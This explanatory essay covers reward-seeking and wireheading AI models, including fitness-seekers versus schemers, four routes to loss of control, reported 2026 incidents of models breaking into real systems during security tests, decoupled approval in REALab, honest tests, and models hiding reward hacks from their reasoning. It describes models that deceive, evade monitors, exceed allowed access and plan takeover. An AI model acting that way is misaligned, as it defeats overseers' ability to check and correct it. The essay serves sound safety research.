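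Good behaviour in training doesn't show how such a model would behave elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

A model may avoid cheating on tests only because it expects a grader to catch it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes this as reward-seeking without reward hacking. So a buyer who sees that a model doesn't cheat in tests can't conclude that it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it.

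A reward-seeker might act as if it were still in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen, describes models that do whatever would score best in training, however strong the evidence that they aren't in training. This makes sense for a model that wants only reward. Suppose it thinks someone will score its answer with probability *p*. An answer that would earn 1 if scored is then worth *p*, and one that would earn 0.5 is worth 0.5*p*, so the first is better even if *p* is one in a million. Such a model would handle customers' requests much as it handled its training tasks, and would carry over any cheating it learned there.

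A model with other motives might act on them when it thinks it is unlikely to be scored. Suppose it could fake a safety report to earn one extra point from a grader, but it also cares slightly about honesty and counts faking as a loss of 0.05 points. If it weighs reward by the chance *p* that someone is scoring it, faking is worth *p* − 0.05. It would then fake the report in training, where *p* is close to 1, but tell the truth to a customer if it thought *p* was only 0.01.

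The same change could make a model worse. If its weaker motive were a desire for power, that motive would have the most influence when the model believed nobody was scoring it.

Training may favour models that always act as if they were in training, because other models will slack off whenever they mistake training for deployment. But Mallen points out that this pressure could be weak. If deployment makes a model more certain that it has left training than it ever was before, then training never penalised what it does at that level of certainty.

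The model might also reconsider what it wants. Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published by Redwood Research, imagines a model that has transformed its surroundings through its own work and knows that its developers aren't training it. Seeking a high reward no longer gives it a particular outcome to aim for, so it might decide to help people, or it might adopt a long-term goal. Mallen thinks the result would be hard to predict, and recommends experiments on how reward-seeking models respond to strong evidence that they have left training.

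Developers could avoid this uncertainty by continuing to train the model on its work for customers, so that there was still a reward to seek. But they would be unlikely to score all of that work. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that the model can then use whatever distinguishes the scored conversations to decide when to obey. For example, if a company trains only on conversations with free users, the model could learn to follow the rules with them and ignore the rules with paying customers.

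### Why fitness-seekers may be safer

A model could do well in training because it wants reward, because it wants each of its actions to be reinforced, or because it wants its developers to choose it for deployment. Mallen calls all such models *fitness-seekers*. He compares them with *schemers*, which behave well in training because they want to gain power later for a long-term goal.

Most fitness-seekers have a modest goal that developers could easily satisfy, such as getting a high score. They therefore have less reason to risk a conflict with people than a schemer whose goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, can't be achieved while people stay in charge.

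Copies of a fitness-seeker also don't share a goal. Developers often run many copies of the same model at once, and schemers with the same long-term goal could work together. A reward-seeking copy wants reward only for its own episode. If it checks another copy's work and earns reward for reporting misbehaviour, it has no obvious reason to protect that copy.

Fitness-seekers are also easier to notice than schemers, at least at first. A reward-seeker has only the current episode to get its reward and may not care who finds out afterwards, whereas a schemer can wait years for a good opportunity. Developers would therefore probably see a reward-seeker cheating in obvious ways before it became capable enough to do great harm.

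These advantages are weakest for a model that wants to be deployed. It has a reason to hide its own misbehaviour and that of other copies, because its developers might withdraw every copy if they found out. It could also be harder to satisfy if it wants to do the company's most important work.

Even after noticing the problem, a company racing its competitors might keep training the model only until the visible cheating stops. Mallen warns that this could produce a schemer, or a model that still seeks reward but hides its cheating. The Claude versions that never cheated in the programming tests show that visible cheating can disappear, but we can't tell from the test results alone what replaced it.

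### Four routes to catastrophe

Mallen nevertheless describes four ways fitness-seekers could lead to people losing control. He calls the analysis inherently speculative. Only the fourth requires the models to take anything by force, and none requires a model to wirehead first.

The most immediate danger is that a fitness-seeker, which tries to do well where someone might check, will produce work that only looks good. AI companies increasingly rely on models to help develop the next ones, so this work could include AI research. Researchers can fairly easily check whether a new training method makes models more capable by running it and seeing whether scores improve. Checking whether a plan for keeping those models under control would work is much harder. Poor AI research could therefore hold back safety more than capability, and leave developers confident in plans that would fail.

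Experiments show that bad work can look convincing. In *OPAL* (2026), AI agents tried to make computer-checked mathematical proofs run with less computation. With a full set of rules for checking that the proofs remained valid, the system accepted 26 of 30 attempts, all genuine, with a median saving of 20.3 percent. Without those rules, it accepted 27 attempts, 13 of them fabricated, and the median saving rose to 32.6 percent. Judged by savings alone, the system would have looked better without the rules, even though nearly half the work it accepted was fabricated.

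This supports the claim that unchecked work can look good without being good, but it doesn't show that the agents were fitness-seekers. *OPAL* attributes most failures under the full rules to overconfidence, with the agent convinced that it had succeeded. Mallen also allows that a model may do hard-to-check work badly, even if it is trying its best, because training gave it little useful feedback.

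A model's motives could also change during deployment. One copy might acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance, because its developers gave it an enormous task, or because it told a lie and needed bigger lies to cover it. It could then spread that goal through shared memory files, messages or code. A copy with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others, unlike one that only wants a high score on its current task, so Mallen expects long-term goals to have an advantage once they appear.

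Cheating can spread between AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, since 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer turned down a teammate's cheat.

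The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a different problem where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. Vaid's experiments make it more believable that a long-term goal could spread in the same way, but they showed only cheating on tasks spreading, and an agent can copy a shortcut without changing its goals.

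Fitness-seekers may also be easy to manipulate, because anyone who can offer them a high score can offer them what they want. A person or a more ambitious AI could promise reward to the copies that help it take power, and could easily keep the promise afterwards. Mallen thinks the offer may not even be necessary, because a model could guess that whoever ends up in charge will reward those who helped, and start helping the side it expects to win. He is quite uncertain about this and doesn't cite any case of it happening. A model that cares only about the next few minutes might ignore such distant rewards.

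The last route is for the model to take control by force. If a model becomes capable enough, this might be a more reliable way to get its reward than trusting people to provide it, especially while AI is upsetting the balance of power. Mallen shares some of the doubt that wanting a high score would directly lead a model to take over the world, but he thinks it might begin with something smaller, such as running an unsupervised copy of itself on the company's computers. That copy would already have something to hide from its developers and plenty of time to think about how to hide it.

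He also doubts that models capable of taking over would still be fitness-seekers, because competition and reflection might have given them more ambitious goals. His argument about force therefore applies most directly to a kind of model that may not exist by the time models can take over. It resembles the argument about an agent that protects a hacked score, since in both cases the model wants something that people could easily give it but might also take away.

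### How long an episode lasts

A reward-seeker has more reason to use force if it thinks its episode is long. Suppose the agent on the power grid receives a reward every five minutes and cares only about the current one. It might falsify a meter reading, but it could hardly defeat the people who run the grid before the reward arrived. If it receives one reward for a whole year, it has time to gain access to other systems, mislead the staff and take control of the database.

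An episode can be shorter or longer than a single conversation. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that does some work and then checks it for mistakes. If the check gets its own reward, it is a separate episode, and the model has less reason to cover up mistakes while checking. But if many conversations contribute to a project that gets one score, they all belong to the same episode.

A model might care only about the reward credited to its current action. If training gives a single score at the end of each episode, this model would behave in training just like one that wanted a high reward for the whole episode. But it would be much less likely to attempt a takeover, because a takeover would be nearly impossible in one action.

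Short episodes offer less protection if different copies of the system cooperate. They could agree to seize the reward system together and then reward every copy that had helped. The copies that ended up in control would have no selfish reason to keep this promise, so the others might not trust them. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because the copies in control would give up almost nothing by keeping the promise, and even a slight concern for the others would be enough to make them keep it.

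Developers could also accidentally lengthen episodes. Suppose a company keeps training its model on real work and scores each action by how much it contributes to the success of the whole deployment. The model might come to treat the deployment as one long episode. Its copies would then share a goal, which would remove one of the main reasons to think fitness-seekers are safer.

### Models that broke into real systems

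AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, but the known cases don't look like wireheading. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to obtain a secret from a fictional company's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and left the connection open.

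In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised only about 1 percent as real during the incident.

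In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite the possible harm. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came just before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

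Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they had done. A wireheading model would have tried to change the result of the test, perhaps by breaking into the program that scored it. The Claude models instead kept looking for the secret information, and the harm came from how far they went to find it. If they could have given themselves full marks, they might have left the outside systems alone.

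An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised it couldn't finish, and used a command meant to end the task. The command failed because of another setup mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish and broke into a system unrelated to the test.

Other incidents that year had different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. In this case, the testers had deliberately given it access. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test reached real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agents were trying to succeed in the test by routes their operators hadn't approved,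 and investigators found concealment. This incident is closer to reward hacking than the four Claude incidents are, and it shows that the lack of concealment in those four doesn't guarantee the same of other models.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) starts from the Hugging Face incident and argues that ordinary training can encourage such behaviour. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each completed task, and completes 40 percent of its tasks if it follows the safety rules and 90 percent if it breaks them. A monitor catches 10 percent of the violations, and the model loses 2 points each time it is caught. Following the rules then earns an average of 0.4 points per task, while breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so training favours breaking them.

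In this example, the monitor would have to catch more than 25 percent of violations for obeying the rules to earn more reward on average than breaking them. But training could also make the model better at avoiding the monitor, and then more training would make it less safe. Baum argues that a model trained this way could treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. It might also learn to obey them only in situations that resemble safety training.

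Experiments support part of this argument. In another task from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, training led models to do more real work, but also to use far more resources without permission when the rules restricted access. Like the Claude models in the security tests, they did their task by forbidden means, and the reward correctly measured what they produced.

Anthropic's findings fit the argument less well. Its researchers found biased reasoning in training runs, but this reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. This suggests that the Claude models didn't learn biased reasoning directly from reward. The findings don't rule out Baum's broader claim that training can reward undetected violations, and Baum was writing about an incident with another company's models.

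When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same on the real internet.

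## Tests and safeguards, and whether the two problems need different ones

### A better score, or a score out of reach

Gaming and tampering seem to need different remedies. If a cleaning robot sweeps dirt under the rug, its designers can make the reward function count that dirt too. But a robot that rewrites its scoring program can also rewrite an improved version, so the designers have to block its access to the program or remove its incentive to change it.

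For some tasks, developers can easily keep an agent away from the computers that calculate its reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that a robot often works in a different place from those computers, and they compare this separation to computer security. Similarly, a developer can keep the tests that score a coding model on a machine the model can't access.

Separating an agent from whatever scores it is much harder when the agent's work brings the two into contact. A supervisor's judgement is safer from the agent's influence when the agent moves objects around than when it has to talk to the supervisor. For example, a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can't do its job without influencing the people who rate it.

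The two remedies also overlap. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and earns reward for profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, and the AI makes subtle changes to the program that calculates the profit. The owners could catch this by regularly selling everything. If the books showed $1 million and the sale brought in $10, they would know something was wrong. Regular sales would make the reward more accurate and expose tampering, but they would be expensive, so the firm might lose a lot of money before anyone noticed.

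### A reward made of blocks

Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab to study agents that can always tamper with their reward. REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. The reward it receives is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block changes only the next reward reading, while moving the other changes all later readings too.

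The researchers also keep a true score, which the agent can't change. They measure tampering by comparing the number the scoring program wrote to the blocks with the number the agent read from them. A difference doesn't prove that the agent was trying to get a higher reading, since it may have bumped into a block by accident. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

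*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a remedy for tampering. In the main task, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

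### How decoupled approval works

Decoupled approval replaces reward with *approval*. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, rather than what has just happened. The agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval at each step, so its discount factor γ can be 0. Such an agent ignores later gains, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. But if it is already next to a block, a single push can still raise its next reading.

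The supervisor could prevent this by scoring each action before the agent carries it out, when the action can't yet have affected the score. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. Its policy draws two actions independently, one to take and one to ask about.
3. The agent takes the action it drew for taking, which may move the blocks.
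4. The supervisor scores the action that the agent asked about, and the agent reads the score from the blocks.
5. The training program uses that reading to make the action the agent asked about more or less likely in future.

Suppose a robot can either clean, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0. Pushing the block adds 10 to the next reading, and the robot currently does each half the time. If it received scores for the actions it took, cleaning would read as 1 and pushing as 10, so training would favour pushing. With decoupled approval, it gets these readings:

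| | While it cleans | While it pushes a block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about cleaning | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Asks about pushing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Cleaning now comes out ahead by 1, which is the true difference in approval. Pushing the block still inflates the readings, but it inflates them equally for both questions. In symbols, the average reading when the robot asks about action *k* is

δ(k) + E[c],

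where δ(k) is the true approval for that action and E[c] is the average amount that tampering adds. Because the robot draws its two actions independently, E[c] is the same for every *k* and cancels out when training compares them. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, relates this method to evaluation by the present reward function, where tampering also can't improve the rating of the plan that involves it.

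### What happened in REALab

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed numbers ever differed by more than 10. Their main results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval for the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
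| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with ordinary reward had an accurate scoring program and still mostly ignored the apples, which supports the claim that a better reward function can't prevent tampering. The agent with a protected reward had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so the accident rate is probably close to that. The better version of decoupled approval matched this 6 percent rate.

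Much of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, switching from reward to approval cut tampering from 78 to 26 percent, and decoupling then cut it to 12 percent. An agent that got approval for the actions it took mostly gathered apples, but it interfered with blocks it came across.

These agents got approval from an unusually good supervisor, a program that had already learned the task using protected rewards. A person would find the job harder because they would have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took. The experiment shows that decoupling can protect good advice, but designers still need a source of it.

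The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Suppose pushing the block adds 10 only when the robot asks about pushing. If the robot pushes the block half the time, asking about pushing gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5. Asking about cleaning always gives 1, so training favours pushing. If the robot pushed the block only 5 percent of the time, the average for pushing would be 0.5 and training would favour cleaning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval still works when such actions are rare enough, but they left careful study to later work.

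Decoupled approval doesn't help against gaming. If the supervisor approves of sweeping dirt under the rug because the floor will look clean, a cleaning robot learns to do that.

### Would it work for language models?

A developer could have a coding model propose two commands, then run one and have a grader judge the other. But automatic tests check what code does when it runs, so they can't check a command that nobody has run. The developer would have to rely on a grader's opinion instead, which the model might learn to game. Decoupling the judged command from the executed one would therefore reduce wireheading but might make ordinary reward hacking worse.

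A language model can also do much more with a single action than an agent in REALab can. The REALab agent needs many small movements to carry a block away, but a coding model can use one command to start a program that rewrites every test. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve large actions like this, which are easier for people to judge. They see this as a reason to add decoupling, since short-sightedness can't prevent tampering that takes only one action.

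A related method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), adds a separate approval score to the reward for each action. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use MONA to encourage a model to care only about the reward credited to its current action, which would make a long plan to seize its reward channel less attractive. For real work, they could then drop the approval score and again credit each action with the reward for the whole task, so the model would be just as useful. However, MONA might instead produce a model with a mixture of other motives.

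### Honest tests

These methods affect which goals a model learns, but a developer also needs to find out what those goals are. Redwood Research describes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated computer system. The developers then check whether the model sets its reward to the maximum or does anything else they wouldn't want.

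A model that wants a high reward for its current episode should accept, even if it realises that the developers will then decide not to deploy it, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode. A small wish for long-term power shouldn't change its decision either, because that wish would have to outweigh a large, immediate reward.

A model offered control of its reward may not believe the offer. Developers often put models in invented situations, and they could interrupt this model as soon as it tampered with its reward and train it not to do so again. Suppose the model expects a reward of 0.7 for doing its normal task, while taking control would earn it 1 if the offer is real and 0 if it is a trap. To maximize its expected reward, it should accept only if it is more than 70 percent confident that the offer is real. A reward-seeker that is 60 percent confident would decline, so the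 test would not distinguish it from a model with no interest in reward.

Developers could build a reputation for keeping their word, or train the model to be more trusting. Redwood Research warns that both may fail. If developers train the model on something too similar to the test, it may just learn to disbelieve honest tests.

A pass therefore shows fairly little. It is evidence that the model is not a reward-seeker that believed the offer. But a schemer waiting for a better chance would also pass, and so would a model that wants to be deployed, because failing could prevent its deployment. Redwood Research suggests a different deal for a model that wants to be deployed, in which developers offer it some harmless work, such as reviewing code alongside other AI systems, in exchange for evidence of what it wants.

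A failure shows more, but it could also come from a misunderstanding. An obedient model might set its reward to the maximum because it took the offer as an instruction, much as the model in Hoang's chess test may have thought it was allowed to use the engine. The test is clearer if the model can get the reward only by doing something harmful or useless, because an obedient model then has a reason to refuse.

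Honest tests could also help show whether a wireheading system would be inert. Since the offer includes the model's weights, developers could see whether it fixes its reward signal or changes its own aims. They could then keep the test running and tell the model when its control would end. If the model tried to extend its control, that would support the prediction that wireheading systems defend their reward. If it believed the developers and still did nothing, that would support the prediction that such systems are inert.

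### What remains after the visible cheating has gone

A developer who finds misbehaviour will usually train the model to stop. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model. Sixty cheat openly, 10 cheat in ways the company can't detect, and 30 don't cheat. If the company rejects every version it catches cheating, 40 remain, and the share of hidden cheaters rises from 10 to 25 percent, even though no version has become better at hiding.

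Training can also make a system better at hiding its tampering. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering and used it to penalise an agent that learned from ordinary reward. The detector had caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on another agent. But the agent that trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without triggering the detector's cut-off. Training reinforced whatever tampering the detector missed, so the agent didn't need any concept of hiding.

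In 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described how this process could end in disaster. In her scenario, a powerful AI called Alex wants things connected with reward, such as approval. It sometimes gets around its developers' controls, for example by disabling a monitoring system to hide flaws in its work. The developers catch and penalise some of this, and Alex gets better at avoiding whatever they might catch. Eventually they see no misbehaviour. Alex keeps working until it is confident that it can take permanent control, then takes it.

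One step in Cotra's scenario about a future system resembles a result Google reported in October 2026. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open talk of such shortcuts fell by 61 percent over the run, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

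If those signs are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that hacking had more than halved, when it had increased by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change, though these were small runs. The model may not have been hiding anything on purpose, since training could have just discouraged certain words, but the developer loses the warning either way.

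Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three similar incidents at another company. It warns that such mistakes will become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems.

Penalising misbehaviour doesn't always teach a system to hide it. Metoyer's simple agents went back to their task when resetting their needs was penalised, but they had no way to hide a reset, and a more capable model may have one. Developers can keep some of their best checks out of training so that the model never learns to satisfy those specific checks. Redwood Research thinks this isn't enough, because other changes to training could still teach a model to avoid notice in general.

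Developers would benefit from knowing why a model's misbehaviour had decreased. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If a developer found that cheating fell mainly because training penalised getting caught, the remaining cheating would probably be harder to detect. These measurements still depend on the developer recognising the trait.

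### Giving the system what it wants

The opposite approach is to give the system what it wants, so that it has little reason to cheat. Bostrom's secret reward tokens were an early version, but they relied on designers being able to make an AI want them. Alex Mallen proposed in 2026 that developers instead satisfy the desires that training has accidentally produced, where this is easy to do.

Mallen compares such wishes to hunger. Wanting food doesn't make someone a bad person, but most people would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise. Hunger can also make a dog more obedient, as long as the trainer can see the dog and controls all the food. If the dog is out of sight or finds some spilled food, hunger makes it less obedient. Mallen thinks developers are like the trainer in the second case when they ask an AI to do safety research they can't check.

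To find out what would satisfy a model, developers could offer it a choice between a guaranteed benefit and a gamble on the outcome it most prefers. They would increase the benefit until the model chose it over the gamble, and repeat the test for different kinds of task. The benefit might be a training update calculated with the maximum reward and applied to weights that the company never deploys. Mallen estimates that running such an update for every answer would add about 70 percent to the cost of running the model.

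If no guaranteed payment is enough, developers could pay in chances. A model that they don't catch undermining their control would get what it wants with probability

p = U + (1 − U) × task score,

where U is the chance it gets regardless of how well it works, and the task score runs from 0 to 1. If they catch it, p is 0. With U = 0.9, a model that does mediocre work and scores 0.5 gets a 95 percent chance, and perfect work raises this to 100 percent. The model has a great deal to lose by getting caught but only a little to gain by working harder.

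The most practical objection is that a model nearly certain of its reward may put in less effort. Developers could train it to work hard again, but that might make it harder to satisfy. Before this extra training, the model might care 50 times as much about losing the reward it already expects as about gaining the extra reward from a takeover. If the training made it care intensely about small improvements in its score, that ratio could shrink.

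Mallen would satisfy a model only if doing so didn't make it much less useful or more ambitious, and would test the effect on usefulness before deploying it widely. He also limits the method to wishes that developers can satisfy separately for each task. For example, if a model wanted the company to store its weights forever, developers couldn't honestly repeat the experiment with different outcomes, because they would eventually either store the weights or not.

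Satisfying the wishes of a model that are easy to satisfy could leave an ambitious goal controlling its behavior, so developers need to know that nearly all of its unwanted aims are easy to satisfy. This is much harder to establish than finding one such aim. Mallen thinks the risk could still be worth taking for a model that is too weak to take over but whose desire for a high score makes its safety research worse.

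The model must also believe that its developers will keep their promise. In the earlier example, a model that was 90 percent sure they would keep it needed about an 89 percent chance of success before it should attempt a takeover. If it were only 50 percent sure, a chance just under 50 percent would be enough. The model has good reason to doubt the promise, because its developers control most of what it knows, including any record of whether they kept past promises.

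A model may also refuse to reveal what it wants. Mallen twice offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 percent chance of something cheap that it wanted. Claude reluctantly chose the donation once and declined to choose the other time, and both times it denied having the kind of preferences he was looking for. He wasn't sure how much to believe this. A model that had such preferences would also deny them if it expected its developers to disapprove.

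Mallen doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. An AI far more powerful than people could be almost certain that a takeover would succeed, and might then prefer that to relying on people's promise. A weaker AI could overestimate its chances and attempt a takeover too. Until then, he expects that granting an AI's easily satisfied wishes will reduce the risk from all four of his routes to catastrophe.

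Guaranteeing a model full marks can address both gaming and tampering. If the model cheats to get a high score, the guarantee removes its reason to exploit its tests or rewrite them. But if training has left it with a habit of special-casing tests, it may keep doing so even with full marks guaranteed. The method also wouldn't help with a system that has made itself indifferent to every outcome.

### What a developer would have to show

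Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system, and rejecting any system that tampers. A developer who wants to deploy a system despite knowing that it wireheads would need strong evidence that it is an exception.

The developer would first have to show that the system still does its work, using a measurement the system can't affect. Kumar and colleagues keep the true score in REALab separate from the feedback the agent learns from, and a deployed system needs a similar separation. On a power grid, for example, engineers could check for power cuts with instruments the AI can't reach. Without this separation, a good record might only show that the system had tampered successfully.

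The developer would also have to show what the system has changed. One test is to restore the original scoring and see whether the system tampers with it again. If it does, it is probably still pursuing a high signal and has a reason to protect it. If it doesn't, it may have stopped pursuing the signal, but it may also be waiting to tamper later or may not have detected the change.

The most important evidence would be whether the system resists when it knows in advance that someone will restore the scoring. Even if it didn't resist in any of 300 independent trials, the developer could be 95 percent confident only that it resists less than about 1 percent of the time. At a rate of 1 percent, a million similar situations in deployment would produce about 10,000 attempts to resist.

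That calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. The developer would have to show that the system believed the tests were real and that nobody had trained it to pass them. If the safety case relied on a promise to let the system keep its high score, the developer would also need evidence that the system trusted the promise and that the developer could keep it for as long as the system cared about the future.

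Finally, the test results would apply only to a system with similar abilities, access and episode length. Kumar and colleagues expect a more capable agent to find tampering easier and to recognise its value more often. A system that left the repair crew alone when it could only send messages might behave differently after an upgrade that let it lock the control room. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests before any change of this kind.
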